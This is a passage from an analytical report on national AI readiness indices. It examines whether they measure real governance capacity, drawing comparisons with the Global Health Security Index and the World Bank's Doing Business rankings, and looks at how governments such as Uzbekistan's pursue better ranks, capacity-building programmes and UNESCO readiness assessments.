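None of the studies by Levy Yeyati, Shin, or Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compared an AI index with fines, inspections, incidents or remedies, and no published study seems to have done so. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues came closest. Their main outcome was the United Nations' index of online government, which covers online services, telecommunications and human capital.

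Countries with high AI readiness almost always did well on it. A combined score from the Oxford and IMF indices explained about 82% of the variation. But as Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge, these indices have overlapping components, which means that much of this result comes from comparing digital infrastructure with itself.

They then ran a harder test, comparing each country with its own past. Using about 495 observations from 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, they asked whether a country whose readiness rose made unusual progress in online government the next year. The effects were close to zero. The changes after governments adopted their first national AI strategies were also small and statistically uncertain.

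This weakens the case that a rising score signals coming improvement, but it doesn't prove that readiness is irrelevant. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, and Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues carried each value forward to the following year, so every country's recorded change in the carried-forward years is zero. That makes an effect hard to find. Few strategies had also been in force long enough to change much.

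They also reversed the test, using readiness in 2023 to "predict" online government in 2022, and found no significant relation. They had found none in the forward test either, so the reversed test can't show whether readiness comes before better services, although they take it as a sign that it does.

Their outcome is also a poor measure of governance capacity. A government could put tax forms and land records online efficiently while giving people no way to challenge an automated decision. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues make a similar point about China, which combines high readiness with authoritarian government.

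### What happened to the Global Health Security Index

Pandemic preparedness is the closest field in which researchers have tested a national index against a major event. The Global Health Security Index was published in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 started spreading. It scored 195 countries, partly on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

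The index's rankings matched early COVID-19 outcomes poorly. By June 2020, the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Brazil were among the worst-hit countries, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021). Jamaica and Fiji, which the index ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus. Taiwan and Hong Kong were doing very well, but the index didn't cover them.

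Most formal tests found that the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well countries responded to COVID-19. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) compared the ranking with cases, deaths, recoveries and tests in OECD countries, and found that it overestimated some countries and underestimated others. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* (2024) cites another study with a similar result across 195 countries.

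*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country's health defences. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but correlations of only 0.31 and 0.37 with COVID-19 deaths per million. Both of these were positive, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. The agreement between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices could be equally weak evidence that they measure a country's real ability to govern AI.

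Later work changed the picture. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the main EU countries and the United Kingdom over time:

| Period | Correlation between index score and recorded COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |

By July 2021, better-prepared countries had lower death rates, as expected. Someone who tested the index only in the spring of 2020 would have reached the wrong conclusion for this group of countries.

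Under-reporting explains some of the early failure. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their infections and deaths, so earlier tests had partly measured how well countries counted. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) examined excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, and deaths that the official COVID-19 counts left unexplained. The index's scores for detecting outbreaks stood out in that analysis, which fits the under-reporting explanation.

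The corrected result only partly supports the index. A correlation of −0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in death rates among a group of fairly rich countries. *The role of universal health coverage and global health security nexus*, a study of African countries, found no association between index scores and infections or deaths, although it warns that countries' own reports may be biased. The evidence is therefore weakest for the countries where donors have the most reason to use such scores.

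*Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index* (2024) describes a mixed literature, including one study that judged the index valid against infectious disease outcomes in general but poor at identifying human-caused threats. Shin concludes more broadly from Goldschmidt's results that a preparedness score can predict outcomes only as well as governments' later decisions allow.

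### Testing an AI index without repeating the mistake

A test of an AI index against recorded incidents would face the same problem with under-reporting. Suppose automated loan systems wrongly reject 200 people in each of two countries. A regulator in one country takes complaints and records 120 cases. The other country has no regulator, and a newspaper there reports 3. A researcher who counted records would find 40 times as many failures in the country with the regulator, and might conclude that regulation did harm.

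Exposure also matters because countries that use more automated systems have more that can go wrong, just as countries with more travellers from China were likely to import COVID-19 earlier. A fair comparison would use failures per 10,000 automated decisions, counted without relying on the regulator whose capacity is in question. Researchers could, for example, have the same team review a random sample of rejected loan applications from each country.

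A single test soon after an index is published would be weak evidence for or against it. The index could look useless in the year after a new AI law, when the regulator is still hiring, and become informative three years later.

### What outsiders can see

Levy Yeyati argues that countries with better statistics, more documents in English and higher survey response rates look more ready than they are. He points to Uruguay and Brazil, whose work on digital government and AI ethics often appears only in Spanish or Portuguese and so is underrepresented in international datasets.

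His regressions are consistent with this. At the same income, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean score about 9 points lower than others on the Oxford index and about 13 points lower on the Global Index. But these gaps would also appear if governments in the region really did less. The Global Index relies on local researchers, so language is a less convincing explanation for its larger gap.

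Levy Yeyati also criticizes the indices for missing useful technology outside formal institutions, such as mobile money in Kenya, farm services in India and financial technology in Nigeria. This is partly why he proposes an index that each country would adapt to its own priorities. The criticism is fair for an index of AI adoption, but it matters less for governance capacity, since a popular payment app doesn't show that anyone can stop its operator from cheating users.

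Local researchers can't solve the problem of unpublished work. An inspector's visit to a bank, a warning letter to a supplier or a ministry's decision not to buy a faulty system may be recorded only in an office's paper files. These actions are some of the best signs of working capacity and the hardest for outsiders to see.

If researchers for the Global Index missed one government initiative on each of the 17 policy indicators, a country would lose about 5.5 points from its final score. Those points would move Niger, which scores 12.0 and ranks 125th, past Uganda, which scores 17.0 and ranks 107th. Nobody knows whether Niger has that much unpublished work, and it may have none.

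Agreement between indices and correlation with income are poor checks for bias caused by missing evidence. If several indices rely on the same published documents, they will give a country similar scores even if they all miss its best work. If richer governments publish more, scores will rise with income even where capacity doesn't.

Index makers could measure the bias by asking officials in five or six low-income countries for unpublished inspection records, staff lists and correspondence with suppliers, then having reviewers verify a sample before scoring each country again. Small changes in the scores would be good evidence that published documents are an adequate guide, while large changes would mean that the published ranks of the poorest countries partly reflect how well their governments put information online.

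## How governments and donors respond to being measured

Once a president has promised a better rank, the government has a strong reason to put more information online. Uzbekistan, a lower-middle-income country, is the best-documented case because its officials have published nearly every step, from the initial score to the target they set and the score that followed.

### From a rank to a target

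Oxford Insights ranked Uzbekistan 87th on its Government AI Readiness Index in 2023. *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (President of Uzbekistan, 2024), a presidential resolution from October 2024, commits the country to reaching 75th place in 2026, 65th in 2028 and 50th in 2030. It also makes the digital technologies minister personally accountable for carrying out the strategy. One task in the action plan is to improve the country's position in AI rankings. Two state bodies had to bring in international experts to study how to do this by May 2025 and send proposals to the Cabinet by September.

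A government booklet then compared Uzbekistan's index results with Kazakhstan's (Government of Uzbekistan, 2025). It attributed the country's weak total score mainly to the technology sector and judged that 80% of that sector's indicators needed urgent action. In October 2025 the president repeated the top-50 goal and announced an alliance of companies, banks and universities. According to Kun.uz's *President Mirziyoyev sets goal for Uzbekistan to join top 50 AI nations* (2025), the alliance's work includes international PR campaigns for the country's AI sector.

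Uzbekistan's rank rose quickly, to 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025. The ministry announced the rise within days of the new index's release, in *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (Government of Uzbekistan, 2025). Officials were still reporting the 25-place rise to the president the following August, according to *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026). The president also wants a place in the top 30 of the United Nations' index of online government, according to *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026).

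Uzbekistan nominally beat its 2028 target three years early, but much of the first jump probably came from having a strategy at all. The Tashkent Times listed Uzbekistan among the lower-middle-income countries that had formalised an AI vision that year. Vision was one of four parts of the Government pillar, which made up a third of the 2024 index. If the parts counted equally, publishing a first strategy could add up to 8.3 points to a country's total (100 ÷ 3 ÷ 4). Uzbekistan had scored 43.8 in 2023, when Kazakhstan ranked 72nd with 48.6.

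Oxford Insights published the 2024 edition in December, about two months after the president signed the resolution, so the rise from 87th to 70th can hardly reflect the strategy's results. The strategy earned points by being published, yet the OECD's policy database presents the rise as international recognition of the strategy's progress from planning to implementation.

Other governments announce their ranks in the same way. Egypt's communications minister credited a 14-place rise to the government's work on AI and its new strategy, according to Middle East AI News. Kazakhstan's AI ministry announced a rise from 76th to 60th, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in AI Readiness Ranking*. None of these announcements seems to mention that Oxford Insights changed its method between the two editions.

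Some ranks also changed after ministers had celebrated them. Shiraliyeva (2026), in *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking*, put Türkiye 48th with 58.10 points, while The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* put it 53rd with 58.91. The second result fits the corrected table, which lists Egypt just ahead of Türkiye. The publisher's correction of its own errors therefore raised Türkiye's score but lowered its rank by five places.

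With so many indices, a government can also choose which result to publicise. Saudi officials have pointed to the country's first place for government strategy in Tortoise's 2023 ranking, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Earns Top Marks in Global AI Index for National Strategy* lists this result among the kingdom's achievements. In August 2026 the communications ministry's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* publicised a top-ten place for private AI investment in a World Bank report. Neither result shows whether anyone checks the AI systems that ministries use.

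### Documented cases and anecdotes

Levy Yeyati argues that governments have begun to "invest for the index", spending on what earns points instead of what their citizens need, but his examples vary in strength.

His claim about Saudi Arabia is partly documented. He writes that a 2024 strategy aims to put the country in the top 15 for AI and the top 10 in the Open Data Index. The strategy dates from October 2020, and the *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), includes the open data target but no top-15 goal. That goal comes from press coverage of the launch, including Sharma's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*. Almost all of the strategy's nine targets have numbers, such as about 300 start-ups and 15,000 specialists, but the only one on regulation, "high maturity of legislative aspects", does not.

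His suggestion that good results on the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI doesn't fit the dates. Both indices first appeared in 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The claim that the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries partly to climb innovation rankings is hard to test. The country appointed its first AI minister in October 2017, when innovation rankings already existed but almost no AI rankings did.

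The best-known example also has the weakest evidence. Levy Yeyati says some Latin American countries publish AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in readiness indices even when they have almost no budget for implementation. He makes this claim in a footnote, calls the evidence anecdotal and names no country. Someone could check it fairly easily by listing each strategy's languages, publication date and budget, but until then it is plausible but unverified.

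Thailand offers better evidence that a score can change policy, because the evidence comes from people involved in the country's AI strategy. Their paper, *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, calls the country's fall in the 2021 Oxford index "a decisive moment". Thailand had scored zero for vision because it had no formal strategy. But a team had drafted one in 2020, and the government formed a committee to continue the work in February 2021. The index therefore didn't start the work, though it may have sped it up or helped its supporters win arguments. The 2022–2027 plan later adopted a top-50 place as a target, according to AITIF's *Deep Dive into Thailand's AI Readiness*.

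The Thai case also shows that responding to a score can be useful. The officials planned to study whether Thailand needs AI laws and to monitor how any such laws are enforced, which no readiness index required.

Kazakhstan passed its first AI law and created its AI ministry in 2025, the year it rose 16 places in a global AI readiness ranking, as Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* notes. The timing alone doesn't show whether the ranking motivated either step. None of these countries is low-income, so there is little evidence on whether the poorest governments try to improve their AI rankings at all.

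### Where the effort goes

Uzbekistan's targets give some idea of what a government works on when it wants a higher ranking. The resolution sets numerical targets for computing capacity, software sales, datasets, AI projects, laboratories, specialists, professors and the ranking itself, but none for oversight, such as the number of systems inspected or complaints resolved. The action plan covers ethical rules and data security, but its last step for each is to submit a draft to the Cabinet.

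The president also gave a new state centre for AI the job of evaluating software and information systems built with AI. This could give the country a working capacity to evaluate AI. But the centre must move towards financing itself, and its listed sources of income include selling shares it receives in start-ups in return for technical infrastructure. It also shares responsibility for improving the country's rank. The centre would therefore have several reasons to avoid publishing a damaging result.

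The 2025 scores fit the idea that producing documents is the quickest way to earn points. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* gives Uzbekistan 80.5 for policy and 79.1 for governance, but 45.9 for infrastructure and 38.7 for development and diffusion. Full marks for policy and governance would have added about 5.1 points to its total of 54.7. That would have been enough for the top 50 in the same release, which puts Egypt 51st with 57.5 points. Uzbekistan could therefore meet its 2030 target without buying more processors or training more engineers.

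In practice it is doing both. It launched a supercomputer in July 2026, and officials have proposed spending another $70 million on computing. Infrastructure counts for a quarter of the total under the new method, so the index rewards that spending too. Outsiders can't tell whether the government would have bought the equipment anyway, and it may be a sensible purchase for a country that wants to use AI. The risk for governance is that countries earn points for processors and strategies but mostly not for a team of inspectors.

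### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's Doing Business report, first published in 2003, eventually ranked 190 economies on how easily a firm could register, get a building permit or enforce a contract. Governments responded much as Uzbekistan has. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to move Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50. Rwanda, which was and still is a low-income country, changed a series of business laws and rose from 143rd to 67th from one edition to the next.

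*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their regulations in response to public ranking and that some reorganised their bureaucracies around it. Nobody has evidence this strong that AI indices affect governments.

Much of the effort went into official procedures. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compares the times that Doing Business reported for procedures such as getting a construction permit with the times that managers gave in the World Bank's surveys of firms. The official times were a poor guide to what firms experienced. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that where the state is weak, a firm deals with officials case by case, so a shorter legal procedure may change little. An AI law could also change little in practice.

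Changes in method also affected countries' ranks. India rose from 130th to 100th in the edition published in 2017, and Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development calculated that the new method explained most of the rise. In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, publicly apologised to Chile for method changes that had lowered its rank, and left the post soon afterwards.

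The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 and announced in December that staff had made irregular changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The corrections moved China from 78th to 85th and Azerbaijan, whose score the changes had lowered, from 34th to 28th.

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 the firm reported that senior managers had pressed the team to improve China's result while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time and later head of the IMF, denied acting improperly, and the IMF's board kept her in the job after its own review. The Bank ended the series on the day it released the firm's findings.

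Some of the conditions that led to the scandal also exist for AI indices:

| Condition in Doing Business | Does it hold for AI indices? |
|---|---|
| Scored governments had power over the publisher | Yes for the IMF and the OECD, whose members govern them. Less so for Oxford Insights. Donor governments fund the Global Index on Responsible AI |
| The publisher sold advice to governments on raising their scores | Possible for Oxford Insights, which advises governments. There is no evidence that a client has received a better score for it |
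| Staff could change data unnoticed | Harder in the Global Index, which publishes its evidence. Easier where a publisher releases only scores |
| One ranking dominated the field | No. Several AI indices compete |
| Money depended on the result | Little sign of it yet |
| A new method could move ranks | Yes, as with the 2025 Oxford index |

The row on money may matter most. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used Doing Business data on starting a business to help decide which countries qualified for its grants. No donor appears to use an AI score this way. With less money at stake, falsified data seem less likely than in Doing Business, but governments can legally write documents to suit an index. If a donor made aid conditional on an AI rank, a low-income government would have a much stronger reason to write such documents.

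In 2021 an outside panel of economists that reviewed Doing Business for the World Bank recommended that the Bank stop selling governments advice on how to raise their scores. AI index publishers could adopt that rule now. They could also follow the example of B-READY, the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, which combines experts' answers about the law with surveys of what firms experience.

### Looking like a capable state

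Isomorphic mimicry means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development projects fail, compare it to the way some harmless snakes avoid predators because they have the colours of poisonous species.

*Looking Like a State* (2013) explains why governments adopt reforms that change little in practice. A donor needs results before its project ends, and a new law or agency is a visible result. The government receives money and approval, while the officials who deal with the public carry on as before. When problems persist, the donor pays for another reform of the same kind. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this a capability trap, because reform continues for years while the state's ability to do anything barely grows.

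Their book *Building State Capability* (2017) cites, among other evidence, an experiment by Alberto Chong and colleagues, who posted ten letters to made-up business addresses in each of 159 countries. All the countries had signed up to the same international rule on returning undeliverable mail, but some returned every letter and others returned none. Signing up to the rule therefore did not show whether a country's post office worked.

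Andrews had earlier studied budget reforms in 31 African countries and found that governments were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and better at passing laws than at following them. In Uganda, for example, Global Integrity, an American non-profit, gave the country's anti-corruption laws almost full marks in the late 2000s but found a very wide gap between law and practice.

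This evidence firmly establishes that a government's formal systems can differ greatly from how it works in practice, but it is weaker on the cause. Spending a budget properly involves thousands of people and takes longer than writing one, so a gap would appear even in a country with sincere leaders. Mimicry is a better explanation when the gap lasts a decade and the government keeps getting credit for its formal systems.

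Governments can cheaply copy many of the documents and institutions used in AI governance. A ministry can write a strategy with a few consultants. An ethics council needs little more than a dozen respected members, and it can advise for years without changing what any ministry buys. A safety institute costs more, but Kenya's seat in the international network shows that a government can get some of the recognition before it has an institute.

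There are signs of a gap between AI governance on paper and in practice. Türkiye has a high Policy Capacity score but unfulfilled commitments in its strategy. It also scores 77.6 for public sector adoption, so it does more than produce documents. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability. This could be mimicry, or it could be that these countries started recently and built the easiest parts first. Most AI strategies and institutes are less than six years old, which is too young to tell the two explanations apart.

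### When a form becomes a function

Defenders of early laws and strategies reply that institutions have to start somewhere, and that an agency with two staff and no cases can grow. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) found some support for this in human rights. Governments often ratified treaties for show, and ratifying didn't improve their practice, but links with international civil society, whose activists could hold them to their promises, did.

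Uganda also provides a counterexample. It passed a data protection law in 2019 and two years later set up a small office to enforce it. An assessor in 2022 might reasonably have described the office as a copy of a European regulator without the capacity to enforce the law. In July 2025, after four Ugandans complained, the office ruled that Google had broken the law by failing to register and ordered it to do so. The ruling shows that a regulator in a low-income country used its powers against one of the largest companies in the world, though it doesn't show that Google's services became safer or that the office could examine an AI system.

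Britain's register of government algorithms had a similar start. The government made registration compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but *The Guardian* reported that November that no department had registered an AI system under the new requirement. Departments published a batch of records within weeks of the report.

In Madagascar, by contrast, the 2014 data protection law provides for an independent authority, but the country still had no working authority several years later.

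In both Uganda and Britain, people outside the government could point to a specific duty and ask why nobody was meeting it. A law that lets people complain makes this possible. Few AI strategies do, because goals such as building an "ecosystem" can't be enforced in court. This suggests that a low-income government with few staff should write the complaints procedure before the strategy, although two successes and one failure are too few to prove this.

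Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn that a new institution can collapse if it is given more work than it can handle, a problem they call premature load-bearing. If Ovanda, the invented country, made its nine investigators responsible for every AI system in banks, hospitals and schools, they might stop resolving the 40 complaints a year they manage now. Copying the whole of the EU's AI Act could therefore do more harm than copying none of it.

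### What capacity-building programmes count

Donors and companies respond to low scores mostly by offering capacity-building, meaning training, money, equipment or advice to strengthen a country's institutions. Donors also recommend other countries as examples to follow. World Bank economists, for instance, point similar countries to Rwanda, Ghana and Morocco.

Offers of support have grown quickly. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. China announced a plan for developing countries at the UN in September 2024, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai. Germany's FAIR Forward programme works with seven countries, including Rwanda and Uganda, on open data, skills and policy. The Canadian and British governments fund African research through AI4D. The table lists some of the main promises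 that included a number.

| Provider | Offer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | AI Skills Coalition, January 2025 | 10,000 people to train in 2025 |
| China | Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | 10 training courses and seminars by the end of 2025 |
| Japan | Pledge to African leaders, August 2025 | 30,000 people to train in three years |
| Microsoft | South African skills programme, January 2025 | 1 million people to train by 2026 |
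| Anthropic, with Rwanda's government and the training company ALX | Education partnership, November 2025 | Up to 2,000 teachers to train, plus some civil servants |

These are targets, so they don't show how many people finished a course. A two-hour online lesson and a year in a regulator's office also each count as one person trained.

Governments report their own programmes in much the same way. Officials told Uzbekistan's president in August 2026 that more than 1.5 million people had received AI certificates, and that 900 managers, 1,000 bank employees and more than 3,000 civil servants had completed specialised courses. That is roughly one civil servant for every 500 people with certificates, and the official account includes no mention of training in how to inspect an AI system.

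Uzbekistan has also joined WAICO. The president's office says it hopes for benefits including joint projects, access to language models and training for specialists. It has reported no money, courses or projects from WAICO so far, which is unsurprising because the organisation is so new.

A third kind of result is a finished strategy, such as those Rwanda and the African Union wrote with outside help. A strategy is easy to report and earns the recipient points on several indices, so both the donor and the government look successful when it is published. Neither has much reason to check two years later whether the lead ministry hired anyone to carry it out.

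### What evaluations of training have found

A long-standing criticism of capacity-building is that donors count outputs instead of performance. *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that most participants in the Bank's own programmes learned something, but only about half of the training substantially changed how people worked or what their institutions could do. Trainees often lacked the resources or permission to use what they had learned when they returned to work.

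Attendance can also mislead because officials may come more for the daily allowance than for the course. *Hunting for Per Diem* (Tina Søreide, Arne Tostensen and Ingvild Skage, 2012), a study for Norway's aid agency, looked at these allowances in Ethiopia, Malawi and Tanzania. The allowances can add a good deal to a low salary, which gives officials a reason to attend workshops whether or not they need them.

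Training can work, though. In an experiment with Ghana's civil service, Michel Azulai, Imran Rasul and colleagues (2020) asked officials to identify problems in their own offices and plan how to fix them. The training improved working culture and performance over the following months. Tax Inspectors Without Borders, run by the OECD and the UN Development Programme, sends experienced auditors to work on live cases with local officials. The programme itself reports more than $2 billion in extra tax collected, a result that a finance minister could at least check.

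### How far the criticisms apply to AI oversight

Counting outputs is at least as serious a problem for AI as elsewhere, since most of the large programmes teach people to use AI. A million new users would increase the need for oversight without adding anyone to provide it. A better sign for a regulator would be whether trained staff later examined a system they couldn't have examined before. Headcounts still have some value where capacity is lowest. If an authority has nobody who can run a test, training the first two people makes a real difference.

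Staff turnover is probably higher in AI than in most fields, because banks and foreign companies pay well for the same skills. If a donor trains six evaluators for Ovanda's data protection authority and 30% of those remaining leave each year, about two are left after three years, but the donor can still truthfully report that it trained six. The country loses less if those who leave join a local bank or university than if they move abroad. Linguists and case officers trained to grade answers in local languages may stay longer, since fewer foreign employers want that skill.

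Short funding cycles also fit AI oversight badly. Uganda's ruling against Google came six years after the law, while an aid project may last two or three years. A regulator needs money every year to test new versions of the systems it has already examined. Donors can disappear, as USAID did between the two editions of the Global Index. Canada's IDRC funded both editions, so short cycles aren't inevitable.

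The criticism that donors decide what recipients need applies most strongly to companies. A company that trains civil servants on its own product is also training customers, and it has little reason to teach them how the product fails or how to switch to another. Yet its engineers may know the product's weaknesses better than anyone. A regulator could accept the training on condition that it covers known failures, but get its test methods elsewhere.

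The criticism is less convincing when applied to governments, because African states have asked for skills, computing and technical help. They may still receive whichever part is easiest to deliver. The Global Index recorded far more countries with training courses than with oversight bodies, which suggests that governments also find courses easier to set up.

Uzbekistan will soon have to choose how to assess the 222 AI advisers it has selected for its regional and local governments. The president wants to use specific performance and efficiency indicators. If those are the numbers of projects launched and people trained, an adviser who persuades a mayor to stop using a faulty system will get no credit for it.

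## Assessments made inside the country and tests of working agencies

UNESCO's method for assessing countries relies on local knowledge. People inside a country might hear, for example, that an adviser had talked a mayor out of using a faulty system, while an index author abroad probably never would. Researchers have also suggested giving agencies real tasks and recording whether they complete them.

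### UNESCO's questionnaire and the people who fill it in

In the Recommendation they adopted in 2021, UNESCO's members told the organisation to help interested governments assess how ready they were to carry it out. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire for this assessment and a plan for running it.

An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team. Ideally, the team includes UNESCO staff, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from business and civil society. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. The project opens with a public event where politicians declare their support and UNESCO trains the team. Near the end, the team presents a draft report at a workshop for comment by a wider group. The final report, which UNESCO puts online, includes a roadmap of institutions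 the country should build or strengthen. Governments can ask for another assessment later to track their progress.

The questions cover five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of what UNESCO wants to know |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether regulators or courts can demand information about how an AI system works |
| Social and cultural | Whether there is enough online text to train AI in every official language |
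| Scientific and educational | How many AI researchers the country's universities have per person |
| Economic | Whether companies mostly buy AI services at home or import them |
| Technological and infrastructural | How far away the nearest data centre is |

UNESCO's follow-up questions go further than most indices. For almost every law or policy, the team must report whether anyone has assessed how well it works. The team must also find out whether officials need special approval to buy an AI system.

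The questionnaire is weaker on the agencies themselves. Only one of its eleven follow-up questions on data protection is about the data protection authority, and it covers whether the authority exists and what its mandate is, but not its staff numbers or the complaints it has resolved. Other questions are of little use to a low-income government, such as the number of top-ranked competitors per person on Kaggle, a website for data science contests.

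UNESCO says it doesn't aim to rank countries, and its rules would make a ranking meaningless. Teams can leave questions unanswered, use local data that aren't fully comparable, and report problems that the form doesn't mention. This flexibility helps a government that wants a diagnosis, because the team can focus on whatever is going wrong.

### Scores for an assessment without a rank

Governments have still announced scores. allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026) reported the results of a six-month study. UNESCO's national consultant said Angola was effectively prepared on 50.9% of the indicators, partially prepared on 32.7% and unprepared on 16%. The headline figure of more than 83% is the sum of the full and partial results. Angola would score about 67% if partial results counted for half, and 51% if they counted for nothing.

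*Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that, at the launch of Nigeria's UNESCO report, officials claimed the country ranked first in Africa. UNESCO does not rank countries, so the claim must rest on some other index.

### How many countries have finished, and what Malawi has done

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of finished assessments. Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026) put the number of countries using UNESCO's tools at 77 in January 2026, but "using" can mean anything from holding a launch event to publishing a report.

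Claims of completion are also doubtful. In June 2025, a Malawian minister announced that Malawi was one of 28 African countries to have completed the assessment, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Must Lead, Not Lag, in Global Ai Revolution*. More than a year later, Malawi was still checking its draft. NCST (2026), the country's science and technology commission, describes a workshop on 22 July 2026 where participants discussed preliminary findings. The team had gathered evidence through desk research, interviews and consultations with government, universities, companies, civil society and development partners.

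Malawi, a low-income country, has held a workshop to validate its AI readiness report. In the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology's *Malawi validates AI readiness report to guide adoption*, the ministry's top official calls the validation a significant step towards a safe AI ecosystem. No law, budget or new post appears to have followed yet, as might be expected after less than three months. No low-income African country seems to have a public record showing that UNESCO's findings led to a change in how an agency works.

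Malawi's officials have also taken part in a separate assessment of digital readiness. UNDP's *Malawi Launches First-Ever Digital Readiness Assessment to Guide Inclusive Digital Transformation* gives the country 1.96 out of 4 and finds gaps in governance, even though Malawi has passed a Data Protection Act. A small civil service may well spend more time on such assessments than on acting on their findings.

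Namibia, which isn't low-income, has got further. Its report found that the country had no laws on buying AI, according to NBC Namibia. The government plans to follow the report with a national AI strategy and an advisory council, according to Gaiseb's *Namibia assesses AI readiness*. A procurement rule might stop a Namibian ministry from buying a faulty system soon, but a strategy or council would not. Laos also plans a strategy based on its assessment.

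### Maturity models and what households experience

UNESCO's method resembles an older one from cybersecurity. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which describes five stages of capacity, from start-up to dynamic. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society, and use the discussions to place the country at a stage on each topic. The topics fall into five dimensions: strategy, culture, skills, law, and standards and technology. The Centre and its partners have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries.

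People at such workshops can describe an institution that has no website, but they know little about people who have never heard of the institution. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) calls the difference between a state's institutions and what its households can use the "last-mile governance gap".

Albayaydh and Flechais, who have both worked on these assessments, did no new household survey. They reread their own earlier fieldwork on smart homes in Jordan, where residents and visitors often didn't know that devices were recording them and had no practical way to object. They then looked for similar findings elsewhere, including interviews with 26 migrant domestic workers in China and a study of smart homes in Kenya. Finally, they read 15 of the more than 20 published reports that used the maturity model and checked each for four problems:

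| Problem | Clearly described | Partly described | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't understand the risks or their rights | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Some household members control devices that record the others | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Complaint channels are hard to find or use | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost or poor connections keep people from using protections | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The last row sums the results for each country. Albayaydh and Flechais give totals of 9, 4 and 2, which don't match their own table.

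Their strongest finding is that no report examines who controls the devices inside a home, whether the country is rich, like Switzerland and the United Kingdom, or poorer, like Bhutan. Making a complaint can also be a problem in both rich and poor countries. According to the Swiss report, people might struggle to find the right authority because several take reports. In the Gambia, people consulted for the 2019 report didn't trust the regulator's hotline as the right place to go.

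But the counts also weaken part of the argument. If 12 of 15 reports clearly describe complaint channels that don't work well, assessors can see that problem, and the information is lost only when someone reduces the report to a stage. Readers interested in working capacity should therefore read the text as well as the score.

The main text describes a first round of coding with AI assistance and no second human coder, but an appendix says that nobody used generative AI for coding and that an independent coder took part. Because these accounts conflict, the counts are best treated as illustrations. The sample includes only two countries that are low-income today, the Gambia and Uganda.

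### Asking the people who would do the work

*Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026) examines university computing programmes, another area that national scores barely cover, in a lower-middle-income country. Oxford Insights had ranked Bangladesh 82nd in 2023, with a fairly strong score for government vision. The study reviewed 35 programmes and interviewed 59 people. It found outdated teaching, too little computing power, few women and almost no instruction in AI ethics, although the country's policy drafts cite UNESCO's Recommendation.

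Regulators will have to hire from those programmes. If graduates have never studied how an automated system can discriminate, regulators will have to train their own inspectors.

None of the 59 people interviewed took part as a government official, although the study's subtitle is "Perspectives from the Academia, Industry, and Government". They were 25 students, 9 lecturers and 25 industry staff. All nine lecturers were men. Sultana and colleagues say each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, which would make at least 44 hours of audio, but they report collecting about six.

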